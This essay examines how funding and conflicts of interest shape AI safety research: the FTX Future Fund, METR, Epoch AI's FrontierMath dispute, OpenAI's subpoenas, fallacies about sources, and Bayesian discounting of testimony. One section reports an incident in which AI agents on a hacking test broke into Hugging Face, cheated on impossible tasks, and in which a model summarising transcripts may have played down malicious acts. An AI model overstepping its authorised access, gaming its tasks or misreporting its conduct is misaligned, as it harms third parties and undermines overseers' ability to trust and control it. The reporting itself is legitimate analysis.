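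Other funders' preferences also influenced research, but by discouraging work on AI safety. A computer science professor told Taillandier and colleagues that if he did more research on AI safety, he would lose funding and couldn't support as many students. So the shortage of papers about losing control of AI before the new donors arrived was weak evidence that the danger was small.

Donors can also pay people to disagree with them. In 2023, Open Philanthropy awarded $225,000 to six entries in its AI Worldviews Contest for raising considerations that might change its views on AI. Several winners argued that the danger was smaller or further off than most people in the field believed. Open Philanthropy chose the judges, but a funder that only wanted support for its opinions probably would not have paid for these essays.

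The choice of people probably matters more than any single grant. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the field forms and spreads its beliefs. They examined its web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions, and interviewed people in the field. They describe a typical recruit as a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and goes on to a job at an AI company. They conclude that several overlapping movements have merged into one community with its own values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge.

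Shazeda Ahmed told the podcast Overthink, in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that the team began in 2022 by looking at the people and projects that Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund supported. This was a sensible way into a field with few professional bodies, but people who have shared a funder are likely to know one another and think alike. Researchers who start with them will find a more united community than they might have found by starting with, say, everyone who publishes on AI reliability. The study is therefore better evidence of how the donors' network operates than of how much of AI safety belongs to it.

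Ahmed also said that most of the people she had interviewed were "very earnest", and that not all of them considered themselves effective altruists or longtermists (people who think the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions). Donors can therefore make their opinions more common without corrupting anybody, by paying sincere people who already agree with them to work on those ideas full time.

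Renewal decisions come later and are harder for outsiders to see. MIRI lists nearly $14.8 million from Open Philanthropy, more than from anyone else. Open Philanthropy said in 2017 that it was often reluctant to provide too much of an organisation's budget, and admitted that this had worried it more with other groups in the field than with OpenAI. Researchers who depend on one funder have an incentive to avoid conclusions it would dislike, even if it never complains. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several areas, including some work connected with the rationalist community that had grown up around Yudkowsky. Moskovitz explained that unpopular grants took up his attention and hurt his reputation, as well as costing money. His wish to avoid these problems affected which projects survived, although it had nothing to do with their quality.

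### Critics of the donors' ideology

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have made the best-known attack on the beliefs behind the funding. On DAIR's page about their paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that much of the drive to build AGI comes from a group of related ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they trace to the eugenics movements of twentieth-century Britain and America. In their view, people who promise utopia through AI and people who fear it will cause extinction share these roots.

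Thiel, Tallinn and Bostrom moved in overlapping circles, and the critics are right that the same people, Yudkowsky among them, often felt both enthusiasm and alarm about AI. But their theory is little help in predicting what anyone will do, because it applies equally to Thiel, who wants AI developed faster, and to Yudkowsky, who wants it stopped. An idea with disreputable origins can also still be correct.

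Another reply is that the worry is older than the donors. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that the "catastrophe" of machine dominance came nearer as machines worked at a higher psychological level. Geoffrey Hinton was working for Google when he became seriously alarmed, and did not need a philanthropist's grant. These examples show that donors did not invent the fear, but they don't refute the separate charge that money has drawn much more attention to it than to other worries about AI.

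Loi and colleagues concentrate on this second charge in a position paper, which has no fieldwork or new data. They object to calculations that multiply a small chance of extinction by an enormous number of future people, because the product will outweigh almost any harm to people alive now. They also think longtermism is convenient for AI companies, because the companies keep their profits if AI stays under control, and nobody will be left to care about profits if it doesn't.

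The objection to the arithmetic is good, but it doesn't apply to everyone who worries about extinction. Someone who thought there was a 5 percent chance that AI would kill everybody within thirty years could be alarmed for people alive today. The claim about convenience is weaker. Worries about control can cost companies money long before any extinction, as OpenAI and Anthropic found in summer 2026, when they paused some of their training. The donors have also funded MIRI, which wants to prevent the leading companies from building what they have promised their investors.

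Loi and colleagues describe in detail one case that they call a direct channel of political influence. An Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The fellowship certainly provided access, but Heinrich had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, so he would have been an obvious choice even without Katz.

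Ahmed told Overthink in 2024 that the people who wanted to stop AI development altogether were not particularly well funded. Most of the money had gone to people who expected companies to keep building more capable AI and wanted to make the results safer. Donors who held shares in AI companies had a financial reason to prefer that work, although many of them sincerely thought a halt was impossible.

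AlgorithmWatch has interests of its own, because it competes for attention and grants with the groups it criticises, but they don't refute its arguments.

### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried said he had gone into finance to earn money and give it away, an idea he took from effective altruism. By 2022 he was a billionaire through FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange he founded. That February he launched the Future Fund, whose staff hoped to give away at least $100 million, and possibly as much as $1 billion, in the first year. Nick Beckstead, who ran it, had previously worked for Open Philanthropy, where he investigated a $3.75 million grant to MIRI, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*.

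The staff gave dozens of outsiders budgets to distribute, and by September they had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes. They also offered large prizes to anyone who could change their minds about the danger from AI. Separately, FTX and Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, invested $500 million in Anthropic.

When FTX's customers tried to withdraw their money in November 2022, it was not there, because Bankman-Fried had let Alameda spend billions of dollars of it. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

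Bankman-Fried's motives are still unclear. Days after FTX collapsed, he told a journalist that much, but not all, of his talk about ethics had been a front. He later said she had misunderstood him. Generosity certainly helped him, since it made a young man in a suspect industry look trustworthy to customers and politicians. But he had said similar things about giving before he was rich, and a sincere believer in maximising good might have persuaded himself that gambling with other people's savings was justified. Observers can't tell from the grants which explanation is right, because he would have made them in either case.

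### Accepting the money, keeping it and trusting the findings

Whether the grantees should have accepted the money depends on what they knew or could reasonably have found out. In spring 2022 well-known investors trusted FTX, and a young researcher with a grant offer could hardly have discovered a fraud that those investors missed. Prominent effective altruists had less excuse. TIME reported in 2023 that Bankman-Fried's former colleagues had warned several of them about his conduct from 2018 onwards. They had reasons to keep more distance from him while he was benefiting from their reputation, even though they did not know he would steal from his customers.

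Even recipients who had done nothing wrong faced a legal problem if they kept the money. The managers of a bankrupt company can often recover, or "claw back", money that it gave away while insolvent, so that they can pay its creditors. A supplier who sold the company something at a fair price and in good faith can normally keep the payment, but a charity has usually given nothing of equal value in return, so its good faith may not protect it. Federal law let the managers go back two years, which covered the Future Fund's whole existence.

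The recipients responded differently. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded, said it would return $1.25 million because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. Effective Ventures, which housed several effective altruist projects, agreed to repay about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. FTX's managers asked a court to let them demand records of $6.5 million received by the Center for AI Safety, which organised the one-sentence statement on extinction. A grantee who had already spent a small grant on rent and computing was in a harder position than an institute that still had the money, although the creditors had the same claim on both.

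The managers also sold the Anthropic shares for about $1.3 billion, which helped them pay customers what their accounts had been worth in November 2022, with interest. The profit did not excuse the theft, since the customers had never agreed to the risk.

Whether to trust the research is a separate question. Suppose a researcher used a Future Fund grant to measure how often a language model gives false answers. The fraud affects the reliability of her result only if it changed what she measured or reported. Keeping or returning the grant would make no difference to the quality of her experiment. Once the fund had collapsed, she had no hope of a second grant from it, so she had less reason to please Bankman-Fried than most researchers have to please their funders.

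Two facts about the Future Fund do justify extra caution, and they would have mattered just as much if Bankman-Fried had been honest. The fund's staff and the outsiders it gave budgets to made decisions fast, so they may have funded more weak projects than a slower funder would have. And FTX owned a large part of Anthropic, so anyone who used FTX's money to compare Anthropic's safety with its competitors' had a conflict of interest.

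The fraud is more relevant to work that depends on the donor's or the author's judgement than to work that anyone competent can check, such as a mathematical proof. For example, a report recommending how companies should govern themselves deserves a closer look if its author had vouched for FTX.

In practice few people check. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. This was a pilot with one person doing all the coding, and so small a sample is compatible with up to about 28 percent of alignment papers citing such a check. Even that would be low for a field whose results may help people decide whether a dangerous system is safe to release. When nobody has repeated an experiment, readers have to rely on the researcher's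 honesty and competence, and they are tempted to treat the funder's reputation as evidence. That would have misled them in early 2022, when Bankman-Fried's reputation was excellent.

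## METR, Epoch AI and the campaign groups: independence and suspected backers

Some organisations in this field neither build AI nor make grants, and they are useful only if outsiders believe them. METR tests AI models, Epoch AI measures how fast AI is improving, and groups such as Encode and The Midas Project campaign about the conduct of AI companies. Anyone who suspects that an AI company or a rival billionaire backs these organisations may ignore everything they publish.

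### Why Beth Barnes founded METR

Beth Barnes worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind before she co-founded METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), according to *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (Filan, 2024). METR began in 2022 as a team inside Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center and became a separate nonprofit the next year.

AI companies test their own models, but they have an interest in the results. Barnes told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that she did not want the gap to keep growing between what companies had built internally and what outsiders had examined. She thought that a company which had spent a fortune training a model would find it hard not to use it, at least among its own staff. She therefore wanted risk assessments to begin before training, and thought that testing only before public release might be too late. In the same interview she said that getting AI's benefits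 sooner was not worth even a 1 percent risk of an AI takeover. Her stated motive was fear of catastrophe, which fits METR's mission of publishing evidence that helps the world avoid "catastrophic mistakes".

### What METR accepts and refuses

METR is funded mainly by donations and has taken no money from AI companies. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, which is housed at the conference organisation TED, and several large American foundations. It also earns a little from a contract with the European Union's AI Office. It can't accept donations from employees of the leading AI companies. It was previously open to such donations if the employees were not senior decision-makers and provided less than half of its funding, Barnes explained in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*. Barnes has also sold all her OpenAI shares to avoid a real or apparent conflict of interest.

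Because of these refusals, METR has to use donated money to compete with the salaries AI companies can offer the researchers it needs. Apollo Research, another testing organisation, has chosen differently. Its staff argue in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be fairly paid, as they are in established industries. Paid evaluators can hire more people and test more models, but they also need to keep their customers.

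METR does accept free access to models and free computing credits. Donors could replace the credits, but only OpenAI can let anyone test an unreleased OpenAI model. METR's *Featured Research* marks 19 of the 22 assessments it lists as partnerships with a company. The other three cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. So METR depends on the developers' goodwill for most of its assessments, though not on their money.

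METR's rules also have a gap, because they exclude employees of AI companies but not investors in them. Its donors include people acting on recommendations from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, does most of his giving. There is no sign that this has influenced METR's work, but a reader comparing its assessments of Anthropic and OpenAI should know about it.

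METR's partnerships also limit what its staff can say. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) quotes an internal rule that staff must base comments about AI companies only on public information. They may point out that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends, but they should avoid sweeping remarks about what a company's models can't do. Companies would be unlikely to give METR access without such a rule. But a researcher who has seen something worrying inside a company can't hint at it, so METR's silence is not good evidence that nothing is wrong.

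People have sometimes credited METR with more authority than it claimed. After its staff tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude, some observers treated the tests as audits. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR's description of the tests as informal pilots, with no formal arrangements or guaranteed access. The testers had also warned that reliably judging GPT-4's dangerous abilities would require experiments on the final version.

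### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI then let three researchers study what happened, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI did not pay for the work but provided computing credits, and that the team used about $400,000 worth.

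The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour, and METR found that it had. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be broken into in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

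This finding is useful, but it draws attention to the test instead of to OpenAI's training. The agreement excluded the questions of how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. One researcher told the team that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. METR published the remark and said it was not allowed to pursue it, so a careful reader can at least see that an important question was left out.

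OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text. METR had the right to describe the terms of the investigation, and it states on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the text notes it. METR could quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning, so it paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases.

Readers can check very little of the evidence themselves. They can compare some dates with Hugging Face's own account, which agrees with METR's about when the agents lost access. To test whether OpenAI had supplied enough data, METR chose 100 of the agents' messages at random, tried to trace each one to a transcript, and concluded that the agents whose transcripts it had were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. Readers can't repeat this test without the transcripts, and METR itself had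 to take OpenAI's word that the roughly 1,300 transcripts were unredacted.

METR also had to rely on AI to read them, because there were far too many for three people. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model's descriptions sometimes played down malicious acts, and could not rule out deliberate deception.

METR's staff admit in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their main conclusions. The pressure came from METR's mission rather than from money, because METR can't warn the world about models it isn't allowed to see.

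One LessWrong reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* praised the researchers but wrote that the investigation could not be called independent "in any sense", because their access next time would depend on whether OpenAI had liked what they wrote. This reader wanted companies to give investigators the access and editorial freedom that American transport accident investigators have. Another reader considered the investigation limited but much better than having only OpenAI's account.

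The second reader seems right about this report, and the first about the arrangement. METR published a good deal that OpenAI must have found unwelcome, including that about 700 agents had joined the attack, so the report deserves a fair amount of trust on the subjects it covers. But OpenAI decided which subjects METR could cover, so the report is no reassurance about the rest. The proposed auditors with a legal right of access would address this problem.

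### Epoch AI and its funders

Jaime Sevilla and several colleagues founded Epoch AI in 2022 to collect data on AI's development and forecast its course. Their stated motive was closer to curiosity and a wish to inform the public than to fear. Epoch AI's *Funders* describes the staff as divided on whether advancing AI will be good for the world, and the organisation as neutral. Three staff members left in 2025 to found Mechanize, which aims to automate all work, and this suggests that the staff did disagree.

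Epoch's donors are much less varied than its staff. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given it about $48 million since 2022, roughly 95 percent of the donations for which Epoch lists an amount. That total includes $22.7 million given in October 2026. Epoch also does paid work for governments, investors and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. It invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. One of its contracts with OpenAI caused the worst dispute in its history.

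### The FrontierMath episode

In November 2024 Epoch announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. The best AI models solved fewer than 2 percent of them. Epoch kept the problems secret, because a model trained on the answers can score well without being good at mathematics. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 percent. The same day, Epoch added a note to its paper thanking OpenAI for supporting the benchmark.

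Many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's involvement. In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained on LessWrong that nobody had told contributors OpenAI was paying, even though they had signed confidentiality agreements and taken care not to email their problems to anyone. Carina Hong, a mathematics student at Stanford, reported that six contributors had told her they did not know OpenAI would have special access, and that most were unsure they would have taken part if they had known.

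Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, replied that the contract had forbidden Epoch to disclose the partnership until around o3's launch. Epoch had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI company was involved, and had not named the company. He accepted that this was a mistake and that Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to tell contributors. A few days later Epoch explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see nearly all the problems and solutions, but Epoch was preparing 50 problems whose solutions it would withhold. OpenAI's promise not to train on the material was only verbal.

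OpenAI's funding and the secrecy about it did different kinds of harm. If OpenAI had paid openly from the start, the mathematicians could have refused to help, and readers could have discounted o3's score in December. But OpenAI would still have had the problems when its competitors did not. Even without training on them, it could have used them to see which of its experimental methods worked best. If the money had instead come from a secret donor who had no AI company and never saw the problems, the mathematicians would still have had a complaint, but nobody would have had a reason to doubt the score.

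So an apology and a disclosure could repair only the harm from silence. Withholding the solutions to 50 problems partly remedied the harm from access. If a model did much better on problems whose solutions OpenAI had seen than on the others, that would suggest OpenAI had used the solutions. But 50 problems are too few for a sensitive test. A model that could solve 25 percent of such problems in the long run would score below about 19 percent or above about 31 percent on a set of 50 one time in three, so a modest unfair advantage could easily look like luck.

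Epoch tested the public version of o3 itself in April 2025 and reported a score of about 10 percent. The result shows why people want an outsider to run the test as well as write it, though it does not prove that OpenAI cheated. The public version was a different model from the one OpenAI had tested, OpenAI may have used more computing power, and the set of problems had changed.

Epoch AI now promises to disclose any research sponsorship or data-access agreement with industry, and asks before taking on a project whether it will have full editorial independence. It has continued to work for OpenAI, and the two partnered in 2026 on an audit of FrontierMath's data. Epoch lists OpenAI as a funder of the original benchmark, but it gives amounts only for donations, not for contracts, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI is a small client or one Epoch depends on.

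### OpenAI's subpoenas

By 2025 OpenAI was asking the same kind of question about its critics. One evening in August, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents, to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. Encode, which began as a student campaign, lobbies for AI regulation. It had filed a brief supporting Elon Musk's attempt to block OpenAI's restructuring and was backing SB 53, the California bill that Anthropic endorsed a few weeks later. OpenAI issued the subpoena as part of its defence against Musk's lawsuit.

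OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding Encode. According to Calvin, it also demanded his private messages about SB 53, including those with legislators and former OpenAI employees. The Midas Project, a very small watchdog run by Tyler Johnston, received a similar demand. Johnston wrote that if OpenAI had only asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". He said the company had instead, in effect, asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public he had spoken to about the restructuring. NBC News counted at least seven nonprofits that had received subpoenas.

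Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended them. He pointed out that Encode had chosen to support Musk in court, and thought it reasonable to ask who was paying for it. That is a fair reason to ask about Encode's money and its contacts with Musk, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI needed messages about a state bill that had no direct connection with the lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, who worked on OpenAI's mission, wrote publicly that the affair "doesn't seem great".

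Calvin said that Musk had no part in Encode, and Encode objected to the demands. OpenAI does not appear to have published any evidence that Musk paid either group, but this doesn't settle the matter because outsiders have not seen the groups' full records. The Midas Project also criticised Musk's company xAI in 2025 for missing its own deadline for a safety policy, which would be strange if he secretly controlled the group.

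Both groups argued that the restructuring would weaken the nonprofit's control over OpenAI. Whether it did depends on OpenAI's charter, its share structure and its board's powers, which would be the same even if Musk had been paying the groups. Much of what The Midas Project published about OpenAI came from court papers, company filings and press reports that anyone can read.

A secret payment from Musk would have mattered in other ways. He might have influenced which documents the groups published and which companies they attacked. Because both groups would have taken his money and lied about it, readers would have had less reason to accept anything that rested only on the groups' word, such as a conversation with an anonymous former employee. Legislators who took Encode for a movement of worried young people would have been misled about how much public support it had.

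The subpoenas could do damage even if they uncover nothing. A large company can easily afford to demand documents, but a group with a few employees has to find a lawyer. Former employees may also stop talking to campaigners if they think OpenAI will eventually read their messages.

### What disclosure does

Authors can also reveal their interests without a court order. For *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues interviewed more than 20 leaders and experts about how to protect AI systems from theft and attack, then ranked the answers. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which AI companies pay to test and audit their security. The disclosure statement lists the recommendations that could expand Irregular's market, including standards for security testing and protocols for auditing AI companies. It also says that two of the three own shares in Irregular and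 that Irregular's researchers helped to design the interviews. A former RAND researcher similarly declares his interest in Watertight AI, a start-up he co-founded that sells tools for monitoring AI agents.

A reader can use this information to decide which findings to treat with caution. Standards for security testing ranked second among cost-effective measures, and a sceptical reader might want other evidence before accepting that result. There is less reason to doubt the top recommendation, a free collection of security tools and guidance, since no one would obviously profit from it. The research organisation RAND, which employed several of the authors, also gave the statement to its peer reviewers before they began and asked them whether the study's design could have favoured the authors with an interest. This is a better use of a disclosure than leaving it at the end of the paper.

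The statement has no entry for another author, who works for Palo Alto Networks, a large cybersecurity company. She may have had nothing to declare under RAND's rules, but the statement gives no reason for including an employee of another security company and leaving her out. Readers also can't tell what the ranking would have been if people with nothing to sell had designed the interviews.

The timing of a disclosure also matters. Epoch's note in December 2024 was accurate, but it reached the mathematicians after they had written the problems. Readers can also learn from a disclosure what to check but have no way to check it. They know from METR's footnote why its staff might have been lenient with OpenAI, but they would need the transcripts to find out whether the staff were.

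## Does a motive bear on whether a claim is true or research is sound?

Readers who learn that METR depends on OpenAI's goodwill, or that Irregular sells the kind of testing its staff recommended, have to decide how much less to believe. Some people reject everything an interested party tells them, and others ignore the interest because they have heard that attacking the source is a fallacy. Which response is right depends mostly on whether readers can check the claim themselves.

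### Fallacies about sources

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim only by where it came from. *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (Ward, 2010) explains it using a distinction that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach made famous in 1938. The "context of discovery" is how a physicist came to think of a theorem, which might involve a dream, a grudge or a grant. The "context of justification" is the facts and reasoning that support the theorem. People commit the genetic fallacy when they treat a fact about discovery as if it settled a question about justification. Ward quotes Ronald Giere's suggestion that the distinction mattered to Reichenbach partly because it implied that a scientist's being Jewish had nothing to do with whether his hypothesis was valid. If so, Reichenbach had a personal motive for drawing the distinction, but by his own standard that motive doesn't affect whether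 he was right.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* describes a closely related fallacy, the circumstantial ad hominem, in which a critic alleges that someone's position rests on self-interest instead of good evidence. In its example, industrialists produce studies showing that their factories' pollution is within the law. Critics may reject the studies as self-serving, but the studies could still be sound. Another related fallacy is the tu quoque ("you too"), in which people reject advice because the adviser doesn't follow it. A neighbour who never exercises may still be right that you should. Critics of Anthropic make this mistake if they argue that AI can't be very dangerous because the people warning about it are building it. The founders may be hypocrites, or may not believe their own warnings, but neither would change how dangerous AI is.

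The origin of a belief does sometimes matter, however. In an example Ward borrows, a car's clunking noise causes the driver to believe that the car needs servicing, and is also a good reason to believe it. Freud argued that people believe in reward and punishment after death because they feel helpless, as they did in childhood, and want protection. If he was right, they would believe this whether or not it was true, so the number of believers is not evidence for or against it.

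Similarly, if a critic showed that people expect an AI apocalypse because they long for a cosmic role, we would have a reason to ignore how many people expect it, but not to ignore their arguments. Ward concludes that criticising a belief's origins can be useful even when it is in some sense fallacious.

### Argument and testimony

People can check an argument's premises and whether they support its conclusion. A reader of I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, for example, can ask whether each improvement would make the next one easier or harder, and whether a shortage of computers would halt the process. The answers don't depend on whether Good was frightened, ambitious or well paid.

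Testimony is different because the speaker wants the listener to accept something the listener can't check. When a company reports that it tested a model for a month and never saw it deceive anyone, outsiders have to trust that the company looked hard and reported everything it found, so a motive for hiding failures is relevant.

The industrialists in the encyclopedia's example were giving testimony. Concluding from their interest that the factories break the law would be a fallacy, but a regulator could reasonably ask for a second set of measurements. Once she had her own measurements, their interest would no longer matter. Lander University's *Ad Hominem and Related Fallacies* likewise gives examples of personal criticism that are not fallacious.

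Most disputes about AI contain both argument and testimony. Holden Karnofsky made arguments against the Singularity Institute's theory of AI that readers could assess without knowing anything about him. He also said that its staff thought themselves unusually rational, which was testimony about people many of his readers had never met.

Motive also matters somewhat for arguments that fall short of proof. Ward notes that extra information can weaken an inductive argument, whose premises make the conclusion only probable, but cannot weaken a valid deduction. If a lobbyist gives six true reasons to expect AI to stay under control, a listener could check all six and still be misled, because the lobbyist might know of ten reasons to expect the opposite. Unless the listener looks for such reasons himself, he is trusting the lobbyist to have mentioned them.

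In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks which experts laypeople should trust. The question arises even in mathematics, because someone who can't follow a proof has to rely on the word of specialists who can. Most people, including most legislators, are in this position when they hear a technical argument about AI. They can rely less on the speaker by asking a specialist with different interests to check the argument, as a court might.

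### How much to discount

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of testimony should change someone's mind. In its odds form, the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a claim are the same as 90 percent confidence in it.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that half of new AI systems are safe, so the odds that any one of them is safe start at 1 to 1. A neutral tester judges 90 percent of safe systems and 10 percent of unsafe ones to be safe. A "safe" verdict therefore has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the odds to 9 to 1, so it should leave us 90 percent confident that the system is safe. By the same calculation, an "unsafe" verdict should leave us 90 percent confident that the system is unsafe.

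Now suppose the developer tests its own system and will lose money if it can't release it. It calls 99 percent of safe systems safe, but also 50 percent of unsafe ones. The likelihood ratio is 99 divided by 50, or about 2, so its reassurance raises our confidence that the system is safe only to 66 percent. But its warning is more convincing than the neutral tester's, because it calls 50 percent of unsafe systems unsafe and only 1 percent of safe ones. That likelihood ratio of 50 gives us 98 percent confidence that the system is unsafe. Courts reason similarly when they give special weight to statements people make against their own interests.

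AI companies may be a harder case, because some critics think that warnings of danger also help sell a product by making it sound powerful. A developer with that motive might also call 40 percent of safe systems unsafe. The likelihood ratio of its warning would then fall from 50 to 1.25, and starting from even odds, the warning would leave us only 56 percent confident of danger. Its reassurance would also be almost worthless as evidence, since it would call 60 percent of safe systems safe and 50 percent of unsafe ones.

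| Who gives the verdict | Confidence in safety after "safe" | Confidence in danger after "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral tester | 90% | 90% |
| Developer that gains from reassurance | 66% | 98% |
| Developer that gains from reassurance and from alarm | 55% | 56% |

It is usually a mistake to treat an interested party's statement as evidence for the opposite. Even when the developer that gained only from reassurance said "safe", our confidence in safety rose from 50 to 66 percent. Its statement would be evidence against safety only if it were more likely to say "safe" about an unsafe system than about a safe one.

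How confident we should be after a warning also depends on how likely danger was beforehand. If nine systems in ten are safe, a warning from the same developer leaves us about 85 percent confident of danger instead of 98 percent. Two people who agree about a company's motives can therefore reasonably disagree about how alarmed to be by its warning.

A motive matters in this calculation only if it changes how often the speaker is wrong, and outsiders rarely know the speaker's error rate. Someone may own shares in a company and still test its products honestly. Critics who call Anthropic's warnings marketing are in effect claiming that Anthropic would give them about as often if its models were harmless. To test this claim properly, they would need a long record of the warnings and of what turned out to be true, which doesn't exist yet. In medicine, however, researchers have compared large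 numbers of sponsored studies with other studies.

### The funding effect in medicine

The funding effect is the tendency of studies to reach conclusions that suit whoever paid for them. The best-known summary, Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), covers 75 papers that compared drug and device studies with and without industry sponsorship. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked well (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). They were 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51), though the reviewers rated this evidence as low quality. Only four papers compared findings about harm, too few to tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

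This effect is large enough to matter but far too small to justify ignoring sponsored research. If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a drug, a risk ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies did.

The reviewers could not explain the difference by the usual signs of a badly run study. Sponsored and independent studies did about equally well on random assignment, follow-up and selective reporting of outcomes, and sponsored studies did better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). Someone using a standard checklist might have trusted the sponsored studies slightly more, even though their conclusions matched their own results less often.

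The reviewers attribute the difference to bias that the checklists miss. For example, a company can compare its drug with a weak rival, or with a good rival at too low a dose, and otherwise run the trial perfectly. Some of the difference may instead arise because companies try not to pay for trials of drugs they expect to fail.

Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues (2023), in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, found that 89 percent of the 409 industry-funded trials in their sample of 600 favoured the sponsor's product. This may not reflect bias, because doctors probably cite successful trials more often than failures, and the other trials had no sponsor's product to favour, so they offer no comparison. The findings on openness are more useful. Of the 303 trials with only industry funding, 92 percent shared their full protocol (the plan for the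 study), compared with 72 percent of the other 297. But other researchers could already get the data from only one of the 303, compared with 15 of the 297. Readers could therefore usually check what the companies had planned, but had to trust their analysis.

The effect seems to be larger where researchers have more room for judgement. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* (Catalá-López, Sanfélix-Gimeno and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 75 studies of whether statins, which lower cholesterol, are worth their cost. The studies reached 89 conclusions, because some reached separate ones for different groups of patients. None of the 54 conclusions from sponsored studies was unfavourable or neutral, compared with 13 of the 35 others.

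Nearly all the disagreement was about people who did not yet have heart disease. For them, 11 of the 19 independent conclusions were unfavourable or neutral, compared with 2 of 16 for patients who already had it. People without heart disease have less to gain from a statin, so the conclusion depends more on what an economist assumes about prices, risks and the distant future. Estimates of the danger from advanced AI also depend heavily on assumptions about the future, so we should expect interests to have plenty of room to influence them.

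A study of statins in animals found the reverse pattern. Krauth, Anglemyer and colleagues (2014), in *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, combined 49 experiments on hardened arteries. Statins reduced the disease by about 2 standard deviations in experiments without industry money, but by only about 0.7 in those with it. The researchers suggest that companies benefit from underestimating a drug at this stage, because human trials are expensive and they want to drop failures early, but benefit from overestimating it later, when they are seeking approval.

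This explanation is plausible but doesn't fit everything in the study. Papers with industry money were more likely to conclude in favour of the statin (18 of 19, compared with 21 of 28 without it), which is odd if companies wanted to play the drug down. Perhaps academics without industry money had a stronger incentive to find large effects, since those are easier to publish. Only three of the 63 papers in the full sample were funded solely by industry, so the study can't settle the question. But it shows that a reader who assumed sponsored results were always too favourable would sometimes correct in the wrong direction.

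### What is known about AI research

Nobody seems to have published a risk ratio for AI research like Cochrane's. Recent studies have mostly measured the share of the research that companies fund, who reads it and which subjects it covers.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share that acknowledged industry funding reached 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, 12 percent of industry-funded papers became highly cited, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding. Industry-funded papers also tend to cite one another. These figures show that companies have a lot of influence over what researchers read, but not that the findings favour the companies, which may simply have hired better researchers or given them more computers.

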